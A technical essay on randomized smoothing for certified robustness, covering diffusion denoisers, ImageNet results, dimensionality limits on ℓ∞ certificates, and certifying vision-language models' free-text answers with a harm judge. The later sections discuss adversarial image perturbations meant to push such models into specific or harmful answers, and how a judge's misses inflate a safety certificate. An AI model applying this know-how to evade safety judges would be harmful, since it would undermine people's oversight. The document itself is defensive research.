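The zeros come from the sample size. At σ = 0.25, even 100,000 identical votes can't certify a radius of 1.

Papers usually quote the best figure at each radius, which here would be 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2. Each figure comes from a different system, and an operator has to choose one. The system that reaches 19% at radius 2 reaches 38% at radius 0.5 and only 44% on ordinary images.

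Some images tolerate much heavier noise than others, so choosing σ separately for each image would help. Doing this naively breaks the proof, because the attacker's version of the image might lead the system to choose a different σ. The certificate would then apply to a different smoothed model from the one running. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if the choice of σ is constant throughout the certified region.

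To guarantee this, Sun and colleagues smooth the choice of σ as well. One smoothed model picks σ and certifies that choice up to some radius, a second classifies the image with that σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up. The extra stage requires about 60% more computation, and Sun and colleagues report relative gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

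### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier has not been trained on images this noisy, so its votes on them are close to useless. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their base models on noisy images, which is practical for an ImageNet classifier but much less so for a large pretrained model. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the alternative of putting a denoiser, a network that removes the noise, in front of an unmodified classifier. The certificate still holds because the proof works for any base model, including a denoiser and classifier combined. The early denoisers were weak, though, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

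Better denoisers turned up in another field. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by restoring noisy pictures. In training, it receives a mixture

$$\sqrt{a_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\cdot\text{noise},$$

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t increases, and it learns to recover x. Dividing the mixture by √a_t gives the picture plus noise with variance (1 − a_t)/a_t. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, therefore look up the step at which this variance equals σ², multiply the noisy copy by √a_t, run the diffusion model once and pass the result to the classifier. (Their diffusion model takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale counts as 1, which corresponds to an equal mixture of picture and noise.)

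A public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a public classifier with 305 million, used together without retraining, raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1%. This was 14 percentage points above the previous best by any method.

Diffusion models train on a full range of noise levels, which accounts for part of the improvement. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, by training one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. When both denoisers cleaned images with noise at σ = 0.5, a standard classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the first denoiser's images and 72.3% of the second's.

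Running the diffusion model once can preserve the object in an image better than the many small steps image generators normally take. Each ordinary step adds fresh noise, and the model fills the gaps with invented detail, so the full process can produce a sharp picture of a different object, while a single step gives a blurry picture of the right one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise found that extra noisy steps lower accuracy on ImageNet. The added randomness seems to do more harm than the number of steps. When Carlini and colleagues tried a multi-step method that adds no noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 rose from 50.8% to 54.0%.

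### ImageNet results since 2019

A denoised image equals the original plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise, so the classifier still receives images unlike those it trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) retrain the classifier on denoised images. They choose the noise with a gradient step so that the denoiser's error is as likely as possible to cause a misclassification.

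In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a network to give similar internal vectors to the same picture at neighbouring noise levels. They then train it to classify noisy images in a single pass, without a separate denoiser.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 500 |
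| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 100 |

The last row has the highest scores, but they come from only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. The lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could easily be chance, but the ten-point lead at radius 1 is harder to explain that way. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested ordinary retraining on denoised images, which scored 68%, 59% and 39%. Compared with that, choosing the noise adversarially gained six images out of 100 at radius 0.5 and one at radius 2.

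Lei and colleagues claim to beat the 2022 method at every radius, but they compared their model with a rerun of that method that used a smaller classifier and got 61.0% at radius 0.5. The 2022 method's original results, from the larger classifier, are still higher than theirs at radii 0.5 and 1.

Their clearer success is speed. On one graphics processor, the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds to certify an image with 10,000 copies. The smaller of their own models took 6 seconds and reached 62.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The slowest method they timed, which denoises each copy in several steps and repeats the process five times, took 52 minutes per image and reached 64.6%.

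Several papers from 2026 also focus mainly on the amount of computation that certification requires. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in the standard way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead uses a second network to predict the vote without sampling, with a one-time calibration on held-out images. This kind of calibration usually controls the error rate over images similar to the held-out ones, which is a weaker guarantee than a separate bound for each image.

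*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time almost tenfold by approximating the network near each input with a linear function, an approximation the standard proof doesn't need. Language models take even longer to certify because they may have to write a complete answer for every noisy copy of the input, though Seferis and colleagues have shown that far fewer copies can be enough.

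### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee from Cohen and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the certifier's random draws, if the certifier returns class A and radius R for the image x, then the smoothed model outputs A for every image whose distance from x is less than R.

The guarantee applies to an ideal smoothed model that uses the exact value of p_A. A running system takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the image and abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies per image and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds to answer and abstained on 12% of the ImageNet test images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the ideal model's decision, but may push p_A down to just above one half, which would make the running system abstain.

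An operator can prevent this by certifying against a higher decision threshold τ, the value that p_A must stay above. The radius then shrinks to σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). In the example with 10,000 unanimous copies, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the radius only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.47. With 1,000 votes, a true share of 60% is far from a tie.

Each certificate applies to one input, so every new picture needs its own. The operator can also certify a picture without knowing whether someone has tampered with it. If the picture as received has a certified radius of 1.60 and any tampering had an ℓ2 size below that, the smoothed model would have given the same answer, right or wrong, on the original.

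Because α applies to each certificate separately, a million certificates at α = 0.001 could include as many as 1,000 false ones on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, argues that this is unacceptable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering α takes significantly more noisy copies. The first objection is fair if "absolute" is meant literally. The second is weaker, because for a unanimous vote, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes exactly twice as many copies for the same radius. If the number of copies stays at 10,000, the radius drops only from 1.60 to 1.50.

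## How the number of pixels and the choice of norm limit the certified radius

The smoothing formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), has no term for the number of pixels. At a given noise level σ, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore requires the same vote share p_A for a thumbnail as for a large photograph. But many attacks work within an ℓ∞ budget, which lets the attacker change every pixel value slightly, and the ℓ2 radius needed to cover that budget grows with the number of pixel values.

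### From ℓ∞ to ℓ2

If each of an image's d pixel values changes by ε, the squared changes add up to dε², so the ℓ2 length of the whole change is ε√d. The table gives this length for three image sizes, the smallest of which is that of CIFAR-10.

| Change to every value | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 336 × 336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 | 4.56 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 18.3 |
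| 16/255 | 3.48 | 24.3 | 36.5 |

Smoothing typically certifies ℓ2 radii of about 1 to 4 on ImageNet. On a 224 × 224 image, dividing by √d turns an ℓ2 radius of 1 into an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66 brightness steps. Values in an 8-bit file can only change by whole steps, so the only file within that radius is the original. The largest radius that Cohen and colleagues could certify on ImageNet, 3.81, converts to 2.5 steps.

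Certifying a given ℓ∞ radius through ℓ2 smoothing requires a much smaller ℓ2 radius on small images. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, smoothed a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 and reached a certified accuracy of 62.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, against 54.0% for the best deterministic method they compared. For 2/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and would be 3.04 at 224 × 224.

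A standard budget in attack research, 8/255, is far too large to certify at that size. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 12.2 is 24.3 standard deviations, so the certifier must show that the base model changes its answer on fewer than about 3 in 10^131 noisy copies. Even if every copy agrees, this takes n ≈ 6.9/(1 − p_A), or about 10^131 copies, at the usual failure probability of 0.001. *RRISE* reports 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 images, or 108 seconds per 100,000 copies. At that speed, 10^131 copies would take around 10^128 seconds.

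The alternative is to add more noise. If the model gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is 3.81σ. A radius of 12.2 therefore requires σ ≈ 3.2, a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white.

### Would a different kind of noise help?

Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 because it spreads equally in all directions. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* later derived a noise shape for each norm that is optimal in a particular sense. For ℓ∞, though, two theorems from 2020 limit what any choice of noise can achieve.

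The first is in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues. It covers the ℓp norms, which raise each change to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. Setting p = 2 gives ℓ2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. For p above 2 and a large class of noise distributions that treat every pixel value independently and alike, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

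$$d^{\,1/p-1/2}.$$

For the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius scales as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, so an image with four times as many values gets half the radius at the same noise level. For the ℓ4 norm, the larger image would get about 71% of the smaller image's radius.

A very crude base model shows where the √d comes from. Suppose the model looks only at the average brightness of the noisy copy and answers A if it is below some threshold. With σ = 0.5 on a 224 × 224 image, the noise mostly cancels in the average, which has a standard deviation of 0.5/√d, about a third of a brightness step. If the model answers A on 90% of the copies, its threshold is only 0.42 steps above the picture's own average, so brightening every value by 0.42 steps produces a tie. Changing the shape of the noise makes little difference, because the average of 150,528 independent values is close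 to Gaussian for almost any distribution with finite variance.

Blum and colleagues drop the requirement that the noise be independent from pixel to pixel. Let g be the lead in vote share that a class needs before the certificate applies. If the certificate has to hold for every possible base model against all ℓ∞ changes up to ε, then the noise η must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\eta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g^2}.$$

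The left side is the mean squared noise per pixel value, and the right side grows in proportion to d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually obscure the image as d increases. They also show that the growth affects at least 99% of the pixel values, so the noise can't be confined to a few of them. If the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value, that distribution must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian.

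### How the proof works

Blum and colleagues note that a certificate for every base model must also hold for the worst-case one. The attacker changes the image by v. If the noise and the same noise shifted by v gave some set of images probabilities that differed by more than g, a base model built around that set would have a lead above g on the original image but a tie on the shifted one. This would violate the certificate, so the two distributions can't differ by more than g on any set.

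Now take noise on a line and a shift of length s, and cut the line into intervals of width s. The shift carries each interval onto its neighbour. It follows, with a little care about adding up the differences, that the probabilities of any two intervals differ by at most g. Intervals far from the centre have almost no probability, so no interval can have more than g. If g is 0.1, the noise must spread over at least ten intervals, and its typical size is then a few times s. (For g close to 1 this argument is weak and the proof uses another.)

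With d pixel values and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the longest allowed changes move every value up or down by exactly ε and have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. Many of these changes are perpendicular to each other, such as those with sign patterns (+,+,+,+), (+,−,+,−), (+,+,−,−) and (+,−,−,+) for four values. In general, there are more than d/2 mutually perpendicular changes that are nearly this long. The noise has to be about as large as ε√d along each of them, so by Pythagoras its total squared length is of the order of d × ε²d. The average squared noise per pixel value is therefore of the order of ε²d.

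For an ℓ2 budget, the same calculation uses perpendicular changes of length ε instead of ε√d, so the noise per value no longer depends on d. The proof also implies that simply certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d gives nearly the best ℓ∞ radius possible with smoothing. The theorem doesn't apply to bound propagation, which doesn't rely on noise, but bound propagation has a different problem because its intervals widen from layer to layer.

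### Putting numbers into the bound

Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 1/800, which makes a large difference at realistic image sizes. The table gives the root-mean-square noise per pixel value needed to certify a radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image. The middle column omits the constant, so it gives only a rough order of magnitude, not a proven bound.

| Lead g | Bound as proved | Constant left out | Gaussian noise, exact |
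|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

If the top class gets 90% of the vote and a single rival gets the rest, the lead is 0.8 and the proved lower bound on the noise is 0.24. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25 still got 67% of the test images right, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out certifying a radius of 8/255 for images of this size. For an image of 11 million pixel values, roughly the largest that recent Claude models accept, the bound is about 2, twice the range from black to white.

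At 224 × 224, Gaussian noise needs a σ about 40 times larger than the theorem's lower bound. In the average-brightness model, independent noise with a finite variance also needs a σ of about 9.5, which closes most of this gap. Only noise that is correlated between pixels, or so heavy-tailed that its average isn't close to Gaussian, could work with a smaller σ.

### Is there a curse of dimensionality in ℓ2?

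"Curse of dimensionality" is the usual name for problems that get rapidly harder as the number of dimensions grows. Several papers apply it to smoothing in ℓ2 as well, generally citing Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*. Their theorem covers any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero, a much larger family than Gaussians. As Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it, the certified radius satisfies

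$$r < \frac{5}{\sqrt d}\;\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A}{1-5\times10^{-7}}\right).$$

Here Ψ⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the noise's length, so a ball of that radius around zero contains a share u of all noise vectors. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the limit stays near 5σ as images grow, because the noise's length is close to σ√d and its √d cancels the one in the factor 5/√d.

The decline appears only if the noise gets weaker as d grows. The poster by Wu and colleagues and the paper by Xia and colleagues both plot the limit with σ = 1/√d. The table compares that choice with a fixed σ, for p_A = 0.999.

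| Pixel values | Limit with σ = 0.5 | Limit with σ = 1/√d |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2.60 | 0.094 |
| 150,528 | 2.51 | 0.013 |
| 338,688 | 2.51 | 0.009 |

At 150,528 values, σ = 1/√d is about two thirds of one brightness step. No operator would choose noise that weak, so the right-hand column reflects the plotting convention more than smoothing itself. A limit of 5σ also hardly matters in practice, because even when 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the certified radius is only 3.81σ.

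The theorem is useful for showing that no symmetric noise, however it is shaped, can certify a radius much larger than a few times its typical size per pixel. For example, in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derive a certified radius for one family of alternatives to Gaussian noise, and this radius converges to the ordinary formula as d increases.

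Wu and colleagues also extend their limit on the certified radius to ℓp norms for noise that is equally likely in every direction. For ℓ∞, the limit does shrink as d grows, and it is about 1.7 brightness steps for a 224 × 224 image with σ = 0.5.

### Larger pictures tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argue that a large image can tolerate more noise, anticipating the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive on such an image. In their example, a hummingbird under noise with σ = 0.5 is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels and hard to recognise at 56 × 56.

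Averaging makes this argument rigorous. Any smoothed classifier for small images with noise level σ can be applied to images twice as wide and twice as high by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels and passing the result to the same base model. The average of four independent noise values has half the standard deviation of each, so the large image can have noise of 2σ while the base model still receives noise of σ. The base model's votes are unchanged, and the certified radius doubles because it is proportional to the noise level on the large image.

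The doubled ℓ2 radius gives no more protection than the original. An attacker who can fool the small classifier with a change of ℓ2 size r can copy each changed pixel into a 2 × 2 block, which produces a change of size 2r that looks the same to a viewer. In ℓ∞, the copied change is the same size as the original, so the guarantee also stays the same.

The argument also changes the meaning of the theorem of Blum and colleagues. The noise needed for a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows in proportion to the image's width, but so does the noise that an enlarged image can tolerate. In their experiment, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64, raised σ in proportion from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and found similar curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius. As they say, this supports their theorem, because the certified radius scales with σ/√d. It also means that the required noise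 did not hide the larger images any more than the small ones.

When images show the same thing at higher resolution, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is about equally hard to certify at every size, and it is already hard on small images. Averaging a 224 × 224 image with noise of σ = 3.2 over 16 × 16 blocks leaves a 14 × 14 thumbnail with noise of σ = 0.2. On CIFAR-10, where an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of only 14% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. Better denoisers could raise that figure regardless of the number of pixels.

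The certified radius grows less with image size for real photographs than for enlarged ones. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the best certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues was 37% on ImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet images are seven times as wide and have 1,000 classes instead of ten. This is hard to reconcile with a curse of dimensionality in ℓ2. But the certified radii on ImageNet are far less than seven times as large. The difference in the number of classes probably explains part of this, and the rest may be that telling apart similar dog breeds takes fine detail that averaging destroys.

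### Fixed patches and tiles

Vision-language models add a complication, because software changes the size of a picture before the encoder processes it. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only 336 × 336 pixels. If a user uploads a picture of 1,344 × 1,344 and the software averages 4 × 4 blocks, an operator could add noise with σ = 2 to the upload and the encoder would receive σ = 0.5. The certified radius for the uploaded file is then four times the radius for the resized image. The operator can also skip the extra noise and certify the resized image directly. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks shrinks the ℓ2 length of any change at least fourfold, so the guarantee for the upload follows. (Ordinary resizing software uses more elaborate filters, which need their own bound.)

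The encoder can still reduce noise by averaging, even though it divides the image into fixed patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The map from a patch to its vector is linear, so it can average the 196 values of one colour in a patch, which cuts noise of 0.5 to 0.036. Self-attention can then combine information from several patches. But training on clean pictures does not reward an encoder for learning to reduce noise in these ways. A denoiser placed in front of the encoder can do the averaging instead.

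Models that process a large picture at its original resolution, in tiles or blocks, can tolerate more noise when the extra pixels make each object larger. Scanning a page at twice the resolution makes every letter twice as tall, and the letters stay legible under about twice the noise. Making the page twice as wide to hold more text of the same size doesn't increase the noise it can tolerate. The tolerable noise then depends on the smallest detail the decision requires, so a question about small print will have a much smaller certified radius than one about whether the picture shows a dog. The experiments of Cohen and Blum and their colleagues don't show how much an encoder of this kind gains in practice, since both used classifiers trained on noisy images.

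### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Xia and colleagues tried to weaken the supposed ℓ2 curse by splitting each image in two. (Their "dual randomized smoothing" is unrelated to the method of the same name by Sun and colleagues, which smooths the choice of σ.) They divide the pixels of every 2 × 2 block between two smaller images, add noise to both, classify them with separate base models and add up the vote shares. The certified radius is

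$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{\text{left}})+\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{\text{right}})\right).$$

The √2 arises because the attacker can split the change between the two halves. The attacker can overturn the combined vote only if the ℓ2 sizes of the two parts add up to at least σ times the bracket. The parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the overall change is smallest when they are equal in size.

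If both halves reach the same p_A as the full image did, the radius grows by a factor of √2. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it rises from 0.64 to 0.91. However, each half has only half the pixels to average over, so by the resolution argument it tolerates √2 times less noise. Dividing σ by √2 cancels the gain exactly. Xia and colleagues still report substantial improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One possible explanation is that real networks average out noise less efficiently than the resolution argument assumes, so they lose less when half the pixels are removed.

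Blum and colleagues suggest reducing images more drastically, with either principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which a set of images varies most, or an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. Smoothing then takes place in the reduced space. Any part of an attack that the reduction discards has no effect, so the certified region can extend much further in the discarded directions.

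However, the worst direction of change determines the radius, and an attacker will choose one that survives the reduction in dimension. Principal component analysis will largely keep changes in overall brightness, because natural images vary a lot in brightness, and brightening every value by 8/255 still gives a change of length 12.2. An autoencoder adds another problem because it isn't linear. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, point out that a certificate in a learned space covers the original input only if there is a verified bound on how far a change to the input can move the learned representation.

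### Learning more about the base model

The theorems about ℓ∞ assume that the certificate must hold for every base model, and the ordinary formula allows for the worst model with the measured p_A. A certifier who knows more about the base model can rule out that worst case. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, where the base model answers B only between −0.66 and 0.66, A got 51% of the vote at σ = 1 and a radius of 0.025. If the certifier measures again at σ = 2, A gets 74%, whereas the worst-case model, with a single boundary at 0.025, would give A about 50.5%. The second measurement rules out that model and makes a larger radius possible.

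*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes one such method, double sampling randomized smoothing, which takes a second vote under truncated noise. Its inventors proved that it can certify ℓ2 radii that grow like √d. This can't hold for all base models, because if the boundary between A and B is flat, the ordinary radius is already the exact distance to it, whatever the dimension. The growth must therefore depend on the base model's decision region having a favourable shape.

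*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead derives a new radius from the Lipschitz continuity of the base model, meaning that the model's outputs change at a limited rate as its input changes. The worst-case model violates any such limit because it jumps abruptly from A to B. This approach requires proving a useful limit for the base model, which is difficult for a large network.

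Attacks give an idea of how much larger the certified radius could be. Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25. For 53% of the certified images, they found a change within twice the certified radius that altered the classifier's prediction, so no extra information could double the radius for those images.

Khilji and colleagues show that the formula for the radius no longer holds if an operator tries to strengthen the vote by discarding noisy copies on which the base model is unsure. Suppose a filter rejects nine out of ten copies and 90% of the survivors vote for A. Substituting 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, but only 9% of all copies both survive and vote for A, and the share that survives can change when the attacker alters the image. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, substitution gives a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes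 at a distance of 0.10. Khilji and colleagues prove that the vote among survivors, however lopsided, guarantees no positive radius unless something is known about the filter.

A valid certificate counts the rejected copies in the total. If 9% of all copies survive and vote for A and 1% survive and vote for B, the full theorem with both classes gives (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.49σ, well under half the invalid figure. Substitution is safe when the set of accepted images is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set that a confidence filter accepts usually isn't convex, and Khilji and colleagues found verified label changes inside the substituted radii for a confidence filter that other researchers had released.

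### Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

The results so far concern what can be proved with one method. Other theoretical work is about whether any classifier could be robust on high-dimensional inputs. It builds on concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional distributions, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that holds half of it.

Images of pure random noise provide an example. If each of an image's 150,528 values is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its average brightness is almost exactly 0.5, with a standard deviation of a fifth of a brightness step. Half of these images have an average below 0.5. Darkening every value by one step, an ℓ2 change of about 1.5, pushes all but about one in 7 million of the other half below 0.5 as well. So if a classifier separates two classes at an average brightness of 0.5, nearly every one of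 these images is within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5 of the boundary.

The main theorems differ in their assumptions, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, explain:

| Theorem | Data | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points on concentric spheres | Even an optimal one |
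| Fawzi and colleagues | Images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian inputs | Any |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any sufficiently concentrated distribution | Any that makes some errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with bounded density in the unit cube | Any, for classes that fill less than half the cube |

Shafahi's theorem is the easiest to test with numbers. An image from a given class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with a probability of at least

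$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where U is the highest density of that class. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and then fewer than one image in three million could be both correctly classified and robust at ε = 2. Yet Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of their ImageNet test images at that radius. Photographs evidently don't satisfy the assumption with a U anywhere near 1.

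The formula becomes vacuous at ε = 12.2 once U exceeds about 10^204. Even confining a class to 99% of the range of each pixel value makes U at least 10^657 on a 224 × 224 image. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, calls a related theorem about spheres "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

Pal and colleagues, however, proved that robust classification is possible in principle if the classes are concentrated in small, well-separated regions. At least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as d grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are concentrated in this way by resizing high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes. They found that the volume occupied by each class did shrink exponentially as d grew, which contradicts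 the assumptions of most of the impossibility theorems.

The smallest distortion their attacks needed to reach a given success rate nevertheless fell steadily as resolution rose, on both ordinary networks and networks built for robustness. Forcing one particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference was smaller at higher resolutions. This makes vision-language models harder to defend, since an attacker often wants a specific answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks.

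There are also theoretical results about the networks themselves, but only for simple cases. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) deals with networks whose weights are random, and cites earlier proofs for trained networks with two layers. If the networks cause adversarial examples, a different architecture or training method could help. Some classifiers already have much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than the impossibility theorems would allow if the data were evenly spread.

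## Certifying a model that answers in free text

Randomized smoothing counts votes for classes, which makes it hard to apply to a language model that answers in sentences. A vision-language model asked the same question about 1,000 noisy copies of a picture may word its answer in 1,000 different ways, so that each wording gets one vote. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens, so a vote over exact wordings would almost never produce a majority.

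Seferis and colleagues add a step after the language model that sorts its answers into a few classes. Everything between the noisy image and the class can then count as one base model in the smoothing proof, including the image encoder, the random choice of tokens and the sorting. Jain and colleagues consider certification most natural for individual perception components and still challenging for a whole multimodal pipeline. Sorting the answers avoids that difficulty, but the certificate covers only the class, not the wording.

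### Three ways to define the classes

The simplest method uses two classes, harmful and harmless. A judge model reads each answer and assigns the label. The text prompt stays fixed while the certifier adds noise to the image. (Attacks that also change the text need a joint certificate, such as the one in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026).)

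Some models control robots by choosing from a fixed list of commands. For the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, the list includes base-forward, gripper-open and base-turn-left-slow. These commands can serve as classes directly, and a simple program can correct any typos.

For general questions, the judge groups answers that have the same meaning:

1. Run the vision-language model on n noisy copies of the image.
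2. Put the first answer on a list, with one vote.
3. For each later answer, ask the judge whether it means the same as an answer already on the list. If it does, give that answer another vote. If not, add the new answer to the list with one vote.
4. Return the answer with the most votes, together with its count.

Suppose the model is asked what is parked outside a shop. The first copy gives "a red bus", the second "It's a red bus" and the third "a red lorry", so the list has "a red bus" with two votes and "a red lorry" with one. If the fourth answer is "a bus", the judge has to decide whether that means the same as "a red bus".

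The order of the answers matters. If "a bus" had come first, "a red bus" and "a blue bus" might both have joined its class. The smoothing proof requires a fixed rule for assigning answers to classes, but here the classes depend on which answers come first. The certifier could solve this with two batches, as Cohen and colleagues do for image classifiers. The first batch would supply the leading answer, and the judge would then decide whether each answer in a fresh batch means the same as the leading answer.

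Grouping works best for short factual answers. Two 300-word descriptions of a street will nearly always differ in some detail, so a strict judge would put them in separate groups and no group would reach a majority. A lenient judge would produce a majority, but the certificate would then allow those details to change.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let p be the true share of harmless answers over noisy copies of the image, and q the share that the judge labels harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge mislabels a fraction ε of answers, the same fraction for harmful and harmless ones. The judge then labels an answer harmless either correctly, with probability p(1 − ε), or by mistake, with probability (1 − p)ε. Adding the two and solving for p gives

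$$p=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the judge labels 950 of 1,000 answers harmless. At a failure probability of α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on q is 0.925. With σ = 0.5 and no correction for judge error, the certified radius is 0.72. Correcting for a judge error rate of ε = 5% raises the lower bound on p to (0.925 − 0.05)/0.9 ≈ 0.972 and the radius to 0.96.

Correcting for the judge's errors gives a larger radius because random errors pull the observed share towards one half, so the true share must be further from one half than the observed one. Seferis and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, an operator who knows only that ε is below one half can use q in place of p, which gives the smaller radius of 0.72.

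The correction is risky if the operator has only an upper limit for ε. If the limit is 5% but the true rate is 1%, entering 5% gives a radius of 0.96 when the correct radius is 0.75. The cautious choice is therefore the lowest plausible error rate, although an engineer would naturally enter the highest.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge labels all 1,000 answers harmless, the lower bound on q is 0.993, and with ε = 5% the formula gives p ≈ 1.05. A judge that mislabelled 5% of answers at random would almost certainly have labelled some of the 1,000 harmful. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, and answers to the same question about the same picture are often similar. A judge with an average error rate of 5% may therefore be right about nearly every answer to one prompt and wrong about nearly every answer to another.

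### Are the errors symmetric?

Harmful answers that the judge labels harmless are misses, and harmless answers that it labels harmful are false alarms. If m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the correction becomes

$$p=\frac{q-m}{1-m-f}.$$

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a language model's overall failure rate is below a chosen limit. The table applies the relationship to the example above, with 950 harmless labels out of 1,000.

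| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.925 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.972 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 1% | 0.906 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 1% | 0.833 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.278 | none |

A judge that misses many harmful answers and rarely flags harmless ones makes the uncorrected radius too large. If it misses 30% of harmful answers and flags 1% of harmless ones, it can label half of the answers "harmless" when only 29% are.

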